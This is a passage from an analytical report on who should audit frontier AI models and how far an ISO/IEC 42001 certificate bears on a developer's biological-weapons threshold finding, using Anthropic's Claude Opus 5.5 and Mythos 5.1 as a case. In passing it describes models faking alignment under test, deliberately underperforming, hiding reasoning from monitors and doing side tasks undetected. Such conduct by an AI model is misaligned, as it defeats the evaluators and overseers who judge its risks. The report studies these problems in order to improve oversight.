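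Brundage and colleagues also want each certification to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and the safety settings. A material change to any of them would flag or downgrade the certification until an auditor had reviewed it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, lasts three years and can remain valid through several generations of models. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

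### The auditor of auditors

Under the same plan, auditors would earn accreditation in tiers. The first tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or capability evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006 is less specific and leaves such criteria to each certifier. The plan would also let a lead auditor subcontract work such as virology to a specialist laboratory, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids, while remaining responsible for the whole audit.

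An overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would supervise the auditors. The United States created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while checking its accounts (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The AI overseer would be a non-profit, so it could compete for specialists by paying more than a government agency. The government would have the final say over its standards, which would give them public authority.

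The overseer could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them, refer serious cases for enforcement and withdraw their accreditation. Its most interesting power would be to have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. If the first team had accepted the 52% score, and the second removed the model's refusals and got 71%, the overseer would have firm evidence that the first audit was poor. An accreditation assessor who watches an auditor at work learns much less, because the assessor never tests the model.

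Repeating an audit works less well when both teams use the same flawed test, because they would report the same score and the overseer would record their agreement as a sign of quality. This is a serious limitation in AI evaluation. Anka Reuel, who studies the subject at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. An overseer could reduce the problem by having the second team choose its own methods, but would then have to decide which method was better whenever the results differed.

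Payment can also threaten an auditor's independence. In established professions, according to Brundage and colleagues, this typically happens once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would need at least ten clients to keep each one to 10%, or seven to stay below 15%. There may not be that many frontier developers. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. Under its proposal, developers could pay for audits at the lower levels, but AAL-3 audits would need another source of funding.

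According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Credits can't pay salaries, but an institute that needs them for its tests still depends partly on the companies. For the wider profession, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, the developer would still pay for the audit but could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

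An overseer could also fall under the influence of the people it supervises. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose filling much of its board with people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. This would require laws in several countries, which they accept may take time. They hope that, until then, customers, investors and insurers will press developers to use credible auditors.

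Strict oversight may also deter auditors. Audit firms usually have far less money than developers, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue, so a small firm could sensibly decline to audit the most dangerous models. The paper therefore recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, drafted narrowly enough that someone remains liable for harm.

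### Audit requirements without a qualified auditor

Lawmakers and companies have begun to promise audits before anyone has settled who is qualified to perform them. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

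An independent auditor may still be incompetent. A firm with no ties to the developer and no knowledge of biology could accept the developer's 52% score without question. The pledge's wording would exclude the developer's own staff but not that firm. An overseer of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would solve this problem, because a law or pledge could then require an auditor with the right accreditation.

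The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations. These organizations would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. In early October, Jefferson Public Radio still described it as a bill before Congress.

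In the meantime, each developer decides what an evaluator must know and may see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) states that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, such as when a model pretends to share its developer's aims while under test. Evaluators also may not hold equity in Anthropic. These criteria are sensible, but the audited company wrote them and decides who meets them.

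Anthropic has given six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's, on terms described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't normally see customer data, legally privileged messages or the architecture of the models, which Anthropic fears could leak because METR's evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

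OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi, reports that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if it tried. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, even if that material supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

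Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, because they can use only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. The two companies' terms also differ in ways that affect how far a reader can rely on the results. For example, an employee's warning could reach the public more easily under one agreement than the other. With standard terms, the hospital group would not have to compare the agreements to find such differences.

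### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

Evaluators have tried to supply those terms. On 18 September 2026, a few days after several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what such work requires. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the letter, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They included people who disagree about who should oversee evaluators, among them Brundage, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes licensing, and Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

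Under the letter's conditions, a frontier company may not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The company should bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings after a limited, time-bound check for sensitive material. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and be protected from lawsuits or loss of funding if their conclusions are unflattering.

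These conditions are stronger on independence than on competence. They include "deep relevant technical expertise" but do not specify how to verify it.

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's own standard for independent evaluations, as an example of how to write such conditions into contracts, and notes its early use by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues also cite it for the principle that evaluators should choose their own metrics and methods instead of checking the company's. Under those terms, an evaluator could have replaced the developer's multiple-choice questions with a test of whether the model helps a novice whose experiment keeps failing.

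Some evaluators have published their own practices. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", and report the result publicly. Apollo warns that this work may have little value if the findings do not influence what the company does next.

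The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. An employee could therefore leave a developer, begin assessing it soon afterwards and receive an offer to return at a higher salary before finishing the report. He adds that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

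Better drafting could close most of these gaps. For example, California's AB 1405 will forbid auditors from negotiating a job with a client during a covered audit. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to be lenient this year, and promises among evaluators can't change that while the developer decides whom to invite. In its letter, the forum itself asks for conditions like these to be codified and enforced, which would require someone with power over the developers.

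### What nine other industries do

A public body with a legal right of entry has that power. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries to work out which parts of AI auditing governments should do themselves. Eight were American. Three of these covered cybersecurity (at nuclear plants, at government contractors and on the power grid), and the other five covered airliner certification, radio device authorization, company accounts, securities risk monitoring and medical software approval. The ninth was the European Union's system for auditing large online platforms.

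The study divides an audit into three steps: developing the audit by deciding what to check and how, collecting the evidence, and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

To explain such differences, the researchers ranked the industries on several measures, most of them rough substitutes for what they wanted to know. They used the length of ISO's standards and the share still under development to indicate how uncertain the risks were, for example, and a standard index of market concentration to show how far a few companies dominated. Public bodies tended to do more where four conditions held:

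- auditors had to handle sensitive information;
- checking the company's claims was expensive;
- the risks were poorly understood;
- failure could badly hurt people outside the company.

They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. The researchers argue that this is because independence matters most when an error could be disastrous, and public bodies are usually more independent than private ones, though slower and less flexible. Efficiency matters more where the stakes are lower and there are many companies to check. A few people can thoroughly examine a handful of new airliner designs, but an agency that tried to examine a constant stream of radio devices the same way would be overwhelmed.

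Tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities meet all four conditions, and few companies build such models. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially "grey-box" and "white-box" ones. In a white-box test, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal workings, and in a grey-box test it gets part of that access. Anyone with full access could leak the model or learn how to remove its safeguards, which is a good reason to limit how many organizations have it. Private firms could handle "black-box" tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, as well as audits of governance and security. A public body would supervise these firms and could appoint them from a pool according to their expertise.

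Under this division of labour, a private firm could give the example developer's model the virology questions and record the answers. A public institute would remove the model's refusals, test for knowledge that its answers had not shown, and judge whether the results supported the developer's conclusion about the threshold.

The study acknowledges that it describes who audits what but does not assess whether the audits work. For example, it did not test whether close government inspection of airliners makes flying safer. It assumes that a system performs well when the type of auditor suits the conditions in the industry. Its nine cases, ranked on measures such as the number of news results about an industry's risks, can suggest a sensible pattern but can't show that copying it would make AI safer.

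### Whether public evaluators would have the staff and the freedom

Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI might take hundreds of public employees, as nuclear safety does, in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. They call the figure a rough first approximation and suggest funding the work with a mix of public money and industry fees.

Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes in-house government testing as costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. Scale stood to benefit from this conclusion, since it sells AI services and had just won a role as an outside evaluator. Under its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two would develop tests together and Scale would run them for developers that volunteered. This resembles the division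 of work that Stein and colleagues recommend for less sensitive tests. It does little for the most sensitive tests, which need people who can work with a model's inner workings and also understand pathogens or cyberattacks. Such people are scarce, and developers want to hire them too.

The demand may also be smaller than Scale suggests if public bodies concentrate on the few models closest to a dangerous threshold. Testing ten such models a year, with a team of 12 on each for three months, would take 30 full-time testers, plus managers and support staff. The number would rise quickly if the institute also tested every significant update.

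A public evaluator doesn't have to please a client, but ministers can cut its budget, replace its director or tell it to study something else. A government may not welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to release if it wants to buy the model for its armed forces or regards the developer as a national champion. In the United States, NPR interpreted the White House accord as a signal that no regulation was coming for now. If so, an agency whose findings called for regulation would be in an awkward position. Brundage and colleagues prefer an ecosystem of private auditors partly because it would not rely entirely on governments to have the expertise and agility to keep standards high.

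Political pressure on a public institute is easier to detect when institutes in several countries test the same model. An international network of public AI institutes completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Institutes that follow common methods can compare their results, and one that found nothing where others had found a serious problem would be expected to explain the difference. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results would also help protect institutes from such pressure.

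Public institutes also need a right of access. Testing under the Scale agreement was voluntary, and a public institute that depends on invitations faces the same pressure as METR or Apollo to stay on good terms with the developer. Stein and colleagues recommend guaranteed access for public bodies and suggest that legislators consider requiring audits by law. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to comply with the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Even if developers cooperated reluctantly, a right of access would still let institutes test unreleased models that they might otherwise not see.

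### How an insurer's capital changes the incentives

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, points to the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money by underestimating it.

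Industrial safety has combined inspection and insurance before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the beginning of the first TÜV. An association that insures the boilers it inspects has a financial reason to find defects, because it pays when a boiler explodes.

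An AI insurer would be in a similar position. Say a law requires the example developer to carry $500 million of cover, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 per year. The average annual cost of claims would then be $500,000. If the developer's safeguards had a hidden fault that raised the chance to one in 100, the average cost would be $5 million:

$500 million × 0.01 = $5 million

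Missing the fault would therefore cost the insurer an average of $4.5 million a year. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would pay for itself within a year if it had at least a 22% chance of finding such a fault and getting it fixed. By contrast, a verifier hired by the developer would collect its fee whether or not it found the fault, and it might lose the client if it searched thoroughly.

The insurer could also act on smaller problems, such as by raising the premium slightly at renewal if the developer ran its safety tests late. The developer might look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would take on the risk itself.

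An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only if the developer would have to pay for it. Ball's proposed safe harbour would therefore reduce the insurer's incentive to prevent misuse by others. And if officials never learn which model a poisoner or hacker used, no victim can bring a claim against its developer.

### Losses too rare to price and too large to cover

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims. They have millions of these for motor insurance but none for an AI catastrophe. A few developers' clean records do little to help an insurer, or a licensing authority, distinguish an annual risk of one in 100 from one in 1,000, yet the fair premium for the first is ten times that for the second. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI risks as novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterized, and note that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from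 AI altogether.

Competition between insurers can make the pricing worse. When several insurers guess at an unknown risk, the one that underestimates it most can offer the lowest premium and win the developer's business. If the true risk of a major claim were one in 100 per year, that insurer would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Its managers could collect bonuses for a decade on a badly underpriced policy, so having the insurer's capital at risk gives them less reason to price carefully than it first appears to.

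A separate problem is that losses could far exceed the insurer's coverage. If a catastrophe did $50 billion of damage and the policy covered $500 million, the insurer would bear 1% of the harm. It would still want to make the catastrophe less likely, but it would gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the damage in half, because $25 billion would still exhaust the policy. Requiring $50 billion of cover would restore the incentive only if insurers had that much capital to commit to one developer, and a fault shared by several developers' models could produce claims on all their policies at once. A state could promise to cover losses above the private limit, but it would then have a large financial stake of its own and would need evaluators it trusted to protect that stake.

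Supporters can answer that insurance can be useful without pricing the worst case. AI agents attacked outside companies several times in 2026, and insurers can add up the costs of incidents that size. An insurer that demanded better containment after such claims would probably reduce the chance of a larger incident. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of using AI and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A developer's decision about a biological threshold falls mostly in the second group.

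An insurer would still need to know which evaluators were good. It has more reason than a developer to choose well, but it is no more able than an accreditation assessor to observe whether a virology test predicts laboratory skill. Brundage and colleagues see audits as the source of the standardized data that insurers need before they can offer cover, so mandatory insurance may depend on an audit profession instead of replacing one.

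| | Audit profession with an overseer | Public evaluators | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer at first, though Brundage and colleagues want to move away from this | The government, which does the most sensitive tests itself and can appoint private firms for the rest | The insurer |
| Who pays? | The developer at lower assurance levels; another source from AAL-3 upwards | Taxpayers and industry fees | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums |
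| Who can disqualify it? | The overseer, by revoking accreditation | The government, for private firms; the legislature or ministers, for the public body | The insurer, by refusing to rely on its reports |

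## What a management-system certificate says about a capability threshold decision

An insurer, a licensing agency and a hospital group that wants to buy access to a model need to know whether the developer's threshold determination is valid. The developer may give them a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that auditors found staff following the developer's process, but it does not show that the tests behind the determination measured the danger. It can still make it somewhat more likely that the determination is sound, and how much depends on which step of the developer's reasoning is weak.

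### The steps from a test to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational and professional testing, developed a way to examine such reasoning. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. He says anyone defending a use should write out each inference from the candidate's performance to the final decision and look for evidence on each, especially the doubtful ones.

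For example, a driving examiner gives a candidate 34 points out of 40, and the candidate gets a licence. The decision rests on four assumptions: the examiner marked correctly, the candidate would do about as well on another route, people drive alone much as they drive beside an examiner, and the pass mark separates safe drivers from unsafe ones. A neat and complete mark sheet supports only the first assumption, and even careful marking can't show how the candidate handles junctions if the route had none.

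A threshold determination depends on five inferences of this kind:

- the tasks represent the danger that the threshold describes;
- the model showed its full ability on them;
- the graders scored its answers correctly;
- the result carries over to real use;
- the cutoff marks the stated level of risk.

Failing to measure full ability is a bigger worry when testing a model than in most examinations. A learner driver wants to pass and so tries hard, but a model may refuse to answer, or do badly because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

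Small doubts add up over five steps. If a developer were 90% sure of each inference, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The conclusion could still be right if an inference failed, because only errors that hide the model's ability undermine a finding that it is below the threshold. A grader who is too generous, for example, makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so that finding would still hold.

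### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

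Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model on 22 September, states that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released three weeks earlier, states that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that the company had conservatively treated earlier models as if they did. The CB-1 finding is therefore close to "cannot rule out". The CB-2 finding is a plain negative, so it is the one that could do harm if wrong.

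Anthropic reached the negative finding largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the company's tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1: a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (too much or too little confidence in its own figures) and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

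Comparison is a reasonable way to save work, but it adds a sixth inference to the five. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. Most of the evidence that follows comes from the tests of Mythos 5.1, because the later finding relies on them.

### Whether the tasks represent the danger

For CB-1, Anthropic used two long virology tasks about acquiring a pathogen, multiple-choice virology questions with images, and a task in which the model designs DNA fragments that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it relied on a tabletop exercise, two tasks developed with Dyno Therapeutics, and panels of experts who tried to plan an attack with the model's help. One Dyno task is to design RNA sequences, and the other is to predict whether altered versions of a virus shell will still package properly.

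None of these tasks is the dangerous activity itself, for good reason, but some are closer to it than others. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 covers the whole path from designing an agent to testing, formulating and spreading it, but Dyno's tasks cover only one technical part of the design. A model could do very well on those tasks and be useless for the other steps, or do badly on them and still give someone the production advice they lack.

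The determination depends mostly on the expert panels because they cover the whole path. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the finding depends too much on the subjective judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. It recommends more experts and new automated tests of the steps that hold attackers back. Adding experts would help with chance disagreement, but not if the whole panel approached the problem in the same way and missed a route that an attacker would find.

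### Whether the model showed its full ability

Anthropic openly addressed refusals, which lowered the invented developer's score in earlier examples. Several of the tests were prone to refusals, so Anthropic took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, from which it had removed the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

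Part of the evidence that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous comes from a version that may have been worse than the one on sale. Experts who worked with the helpful-only version found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when challenged. Anthropic counts such faults as evidence against CB-2, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the finished model, which reduces the problem, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

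Testers can also underestimate a model's ability by giving it too few resources. On the RNA design task, the model had a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), two hours of tool use and a graphics processor, while human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* puts the price of those tokens at $50 and the wages of comparable scientists at $150–250 an hour, and estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. This comparison is crude because a model may get more done per dollar. The reviewers also ask Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows, which is a better approach than their estimate. A rising score would mean that the budget had limited the result, while a flat one would suggest that the model had shown what it could do.

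Deliberate underperformance is harder to exclude. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of it in Mythos 5.1, but the company ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Whether the scores are right

Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable expert), and another gave it a 0. With only three chemists, the 0 lowers their average from 3 to 2. It may reflect a hard scenario, a bad session or a stricter reading of the scale, but three ratings are too few to tell which.

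Automatic grading has its own errors. The DNA task covers ten pathogens and grades each design on five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. Anthropic warns that the grader may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not, and plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would function in a cell.

Updating a test can also change its results. Anthropic recently revised the software for its multiple-choice virology questions. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is fair when the question is whether a model far exceeds the expert average of 0.221. They matter more when a finding depends on one model being only modestly different from another.

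### Whether the result carries over to real use

The tabletop exercise comes closest to showing a team at work. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. If the model could replace scarce expertise, the teams with microbiologists should have done about as well as those with plant pathologists.

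The generalist teams nearly matched the specialist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design concluded that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees. The specialists were still better at spotting technical details. For example, they noticed that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would involve a trade-off, which the model had not flagged.

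This result points towards CB-2, and Anthropic's finding depends on the reasons it should not carry over. One is that a PhD in plant pathology falls far short of the world-leading expertise in the definition. Another is that the teams only wrote plans and did not have to carry them out in a laboratory. The kind of detail that only specialists noticed might make a real project fail. These arguments are plausible, but an exercise with five teams can't test them.

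Evidence from less expert users supports Anthropic more clearly. A group of its science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model, and graders rated their plans marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory protocols. The fellows found that they needed their own knowledge to ask useful questions, though someone with months to work on it could learn to ask better ones.

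### Whether the cutoff marks the stated risk

For CB-1, Anthropic calls a result notable if the model scores above 0.80 on the long virology tasks or matches the expert average on the multiple-choice questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks, and its 0.58 on the questions was more than two and a half times the expert average. If the first task score had been 0.79, it would have missed the cutoff, but nobody would think the model meaningfully safer. Anthropic avoids this problem by treating the scores as signs that the model may have crossed the threshold.

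CB-2 has no single numerical cutoff. The closest thing to one is the top of the experts' scale, since Anthropic notes that no expert it has worked with has yet rated a model as comparable to a world-leading expert. A different cutoff would be defensible, because a model that earned a 3 in ten fields might be more useful to a weapons team than a person who would earn a 4 in one.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to reword a threshold as it learns more. But a negative finding in September applies to the threshold as worded at that time, so a reader who remembers an earlier definition may misinterpret it.

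Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 but, because it was uncertain, released the model with the expanded biological safeguards already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In 2025 it likewise activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. Such precautions reduce the harm from wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on LessWrong, says they also make the decision harder for outsiders to follow. It proposes warning levels between the thresholds, which partial evidence would trigger. A developer that fixed these levels in advance would have less room for motivated reasoning once it had seen the results.

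### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to check

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, to choose methods, where applicable, that ensure valid results, and to keep the results as evidence. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that can produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated.

The scope of clause 9.1 depends on what the organization decides to measure. If a developer tracks the share of releases that had a signed threshold determination, it satisfies the clause as long as an auditor can confirm that the count of signatures is accurate. An auditor of a developer that tracks capability scores would have to ask how the chosen tests ensure valid results. The auditor could fairly raise a nonconformity if nobody had an answer, but the clause sets no standard for how good the answer must be.

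An Annex A control also requires the organization to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify criteria for using those measures. "Validation" here is the engineering term for confirming that a system meets the needs of its intended use. The standard's guidance on the control mentions test data that represent the intended domain of use. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool but fits a weapons threshold badly, because the danger there comes from a use the developer does not intend. The impact assessment, which the standard requires separately, must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

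The table applies these requirements to the five inferences, assuming that the developer's threshold decisions fall within the certificate's scope and that the developer has not excluded the relevant controls.

| Inference | An auditor must check that | An auditor may also ask | An auditor need not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the danger | The developer has assessed foreseeable misuse and documented its tests | Why it chose these tasks and rejected others | Whether other tasks would measure the danger better |
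| The model showed its full ability | Staff followed the developer's own rules on how to run tests | Which version they tested, with what tools and how many refusals | Whether more time or better prompts would raise the score |
| The scores are right | The developer has criteria for its tests and keeps the results | How it picks graders and handles disagreement | Whether a second set of graders would agree |
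| The result carries over to real use | The risk assessment covers the activities in the scope | What evidence links the test to events outside it | Whether a novice with the model could do the laboratory work |
| The cutoff marks the stated risk | The developer met its own release requirements before deployment | Who set or changed the cutoff, when and why | Whether the cutoff corresponds to the risk in the framework |

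The duties in the second column apply to the management system as a whole. Auditors work from samples, so an audit team could meet all of these duties by following a cybersecurity determination through the process without ever opening the biological file.

Most of the doubts about the CB-2 finding fall in the last column. No clause requires an auditor to ask whether the helpful-only version exaggerated the model's weaknesses, or to find out what the RNA score would be with ten million tokens. An auditor with the right background could raise either point under clause 9.1. But ISO/IEC 42006 largely lets the certifier decide what background is required, and the developer could reply that it had considered the matter and recorded its reasons, which is very close to what the Mythos 5.1 system card says.

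### What the certificate may claim

The rules on advertising certificates are consistent with this narrow reading. ISO/IEC 42006 puts a warning about product labels on the certificate, and the general standard for certifiers goes further. As NABCB reproduces it, a client may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that could suggest the product conforms. Any statement about the certification that accompanies the product must name the certifier, the type of management system and the standard, and must not imply that the certifier has certified the product, process or service.

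A developer may write that a named certifier has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, but it may not write that the certifier has approved Opus 5.5, or any other model, as safe. Describing its threshold-setting process as certified would also be hard to justify, because the certificate covers the management system as a whole, of which that process is one part.

Clients also must not put the certifier's mark on laboratory test, calibration or inspection reports. A system card reports test results too, though it isn't exactly a laboratory report, and a mark beside the virology scores would mislead in the same way. If a client misuses its certificate, the certifier must act, for example by requiring a correction, suspending the certificate, publicizing the violation or going to court.

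The developer in the earlier example probably broke no rule when it told the hospital group that it held a certificate. But it came close, because an answer that mentions only the certificate suggests that the certifier checked the threshold claim.

### Certificates held by frontier developers

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB, so the full chain of supervision applies to it. The certificate predates the Opus 5.5 determination by about 20 months, so only a later surveillance audit could have examined that decision, and the auditors did not have to include it in their sample.

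Large cloud companies tend to certify named services. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic. A hospital that used Claude through Bedrock would be buying a certified service, but the certificate concerns how Amazon manages that service. It would not cover a decision that Anthropic's staff had made about biological weapons before Amazon received the model.

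A buyer should therefore read the scope line first. A scope of "Development and provision of general-purpose language models" plausibly covers pre-release tests. A scope that lists only a chat product and an API might exclude them, because the developer makes its threshold decision before the product exists.

### The case that certification bears on validity

One argument for certification is that many faults that ruin a capability threshold decision are ordinary process failures, such as testing the wrong version of the model, leaving a safeguard switched on, losing logs or choosing the cutoff after seeing the score. Auditors are good at finding these faults, and a developer that knows an auditor will ask for the logs is more likely to keep them.

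In the Mythos 5.1 system card, for example, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot of the model, but a few pages later it attributes several of the scores to an earlier helpful-only version. The two statements may be compatible, depending on how much the first was meant to cover. But the version tested matters to the validity of the result, and an auditor could establish it in an afternoon, without knowing any virology, by tracing version numbers from the test log to the release decision. The same auditor could check whether someone had reviewed and approved the change to the virology questions that reversed the ranking of two models.

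A stronger argument is that auditors can hold a developer to its own safety framework. According to NABCB, audit criteria include both the standard and the processes and documents that the client has developed for its management system. Suppose a framework requires staff to test a version of the model without refusals, give it at least the resources a human expert would have, and report how the score changes with the budget. If the framework is part of the management system, an auditor can cite a failure to meet any of these requirements as a nonconformity. The developer would have turned a scientific question about the model's full ability into one that an auditor can check.

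Legal duties can enter an audit in the same way. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. One objective of every management-system audit is to determine whether the system can ensure that the client meets applicable laws, though the audit does not establish that the client has complied. As more laws require justified tests, auditors will have more to ask about.

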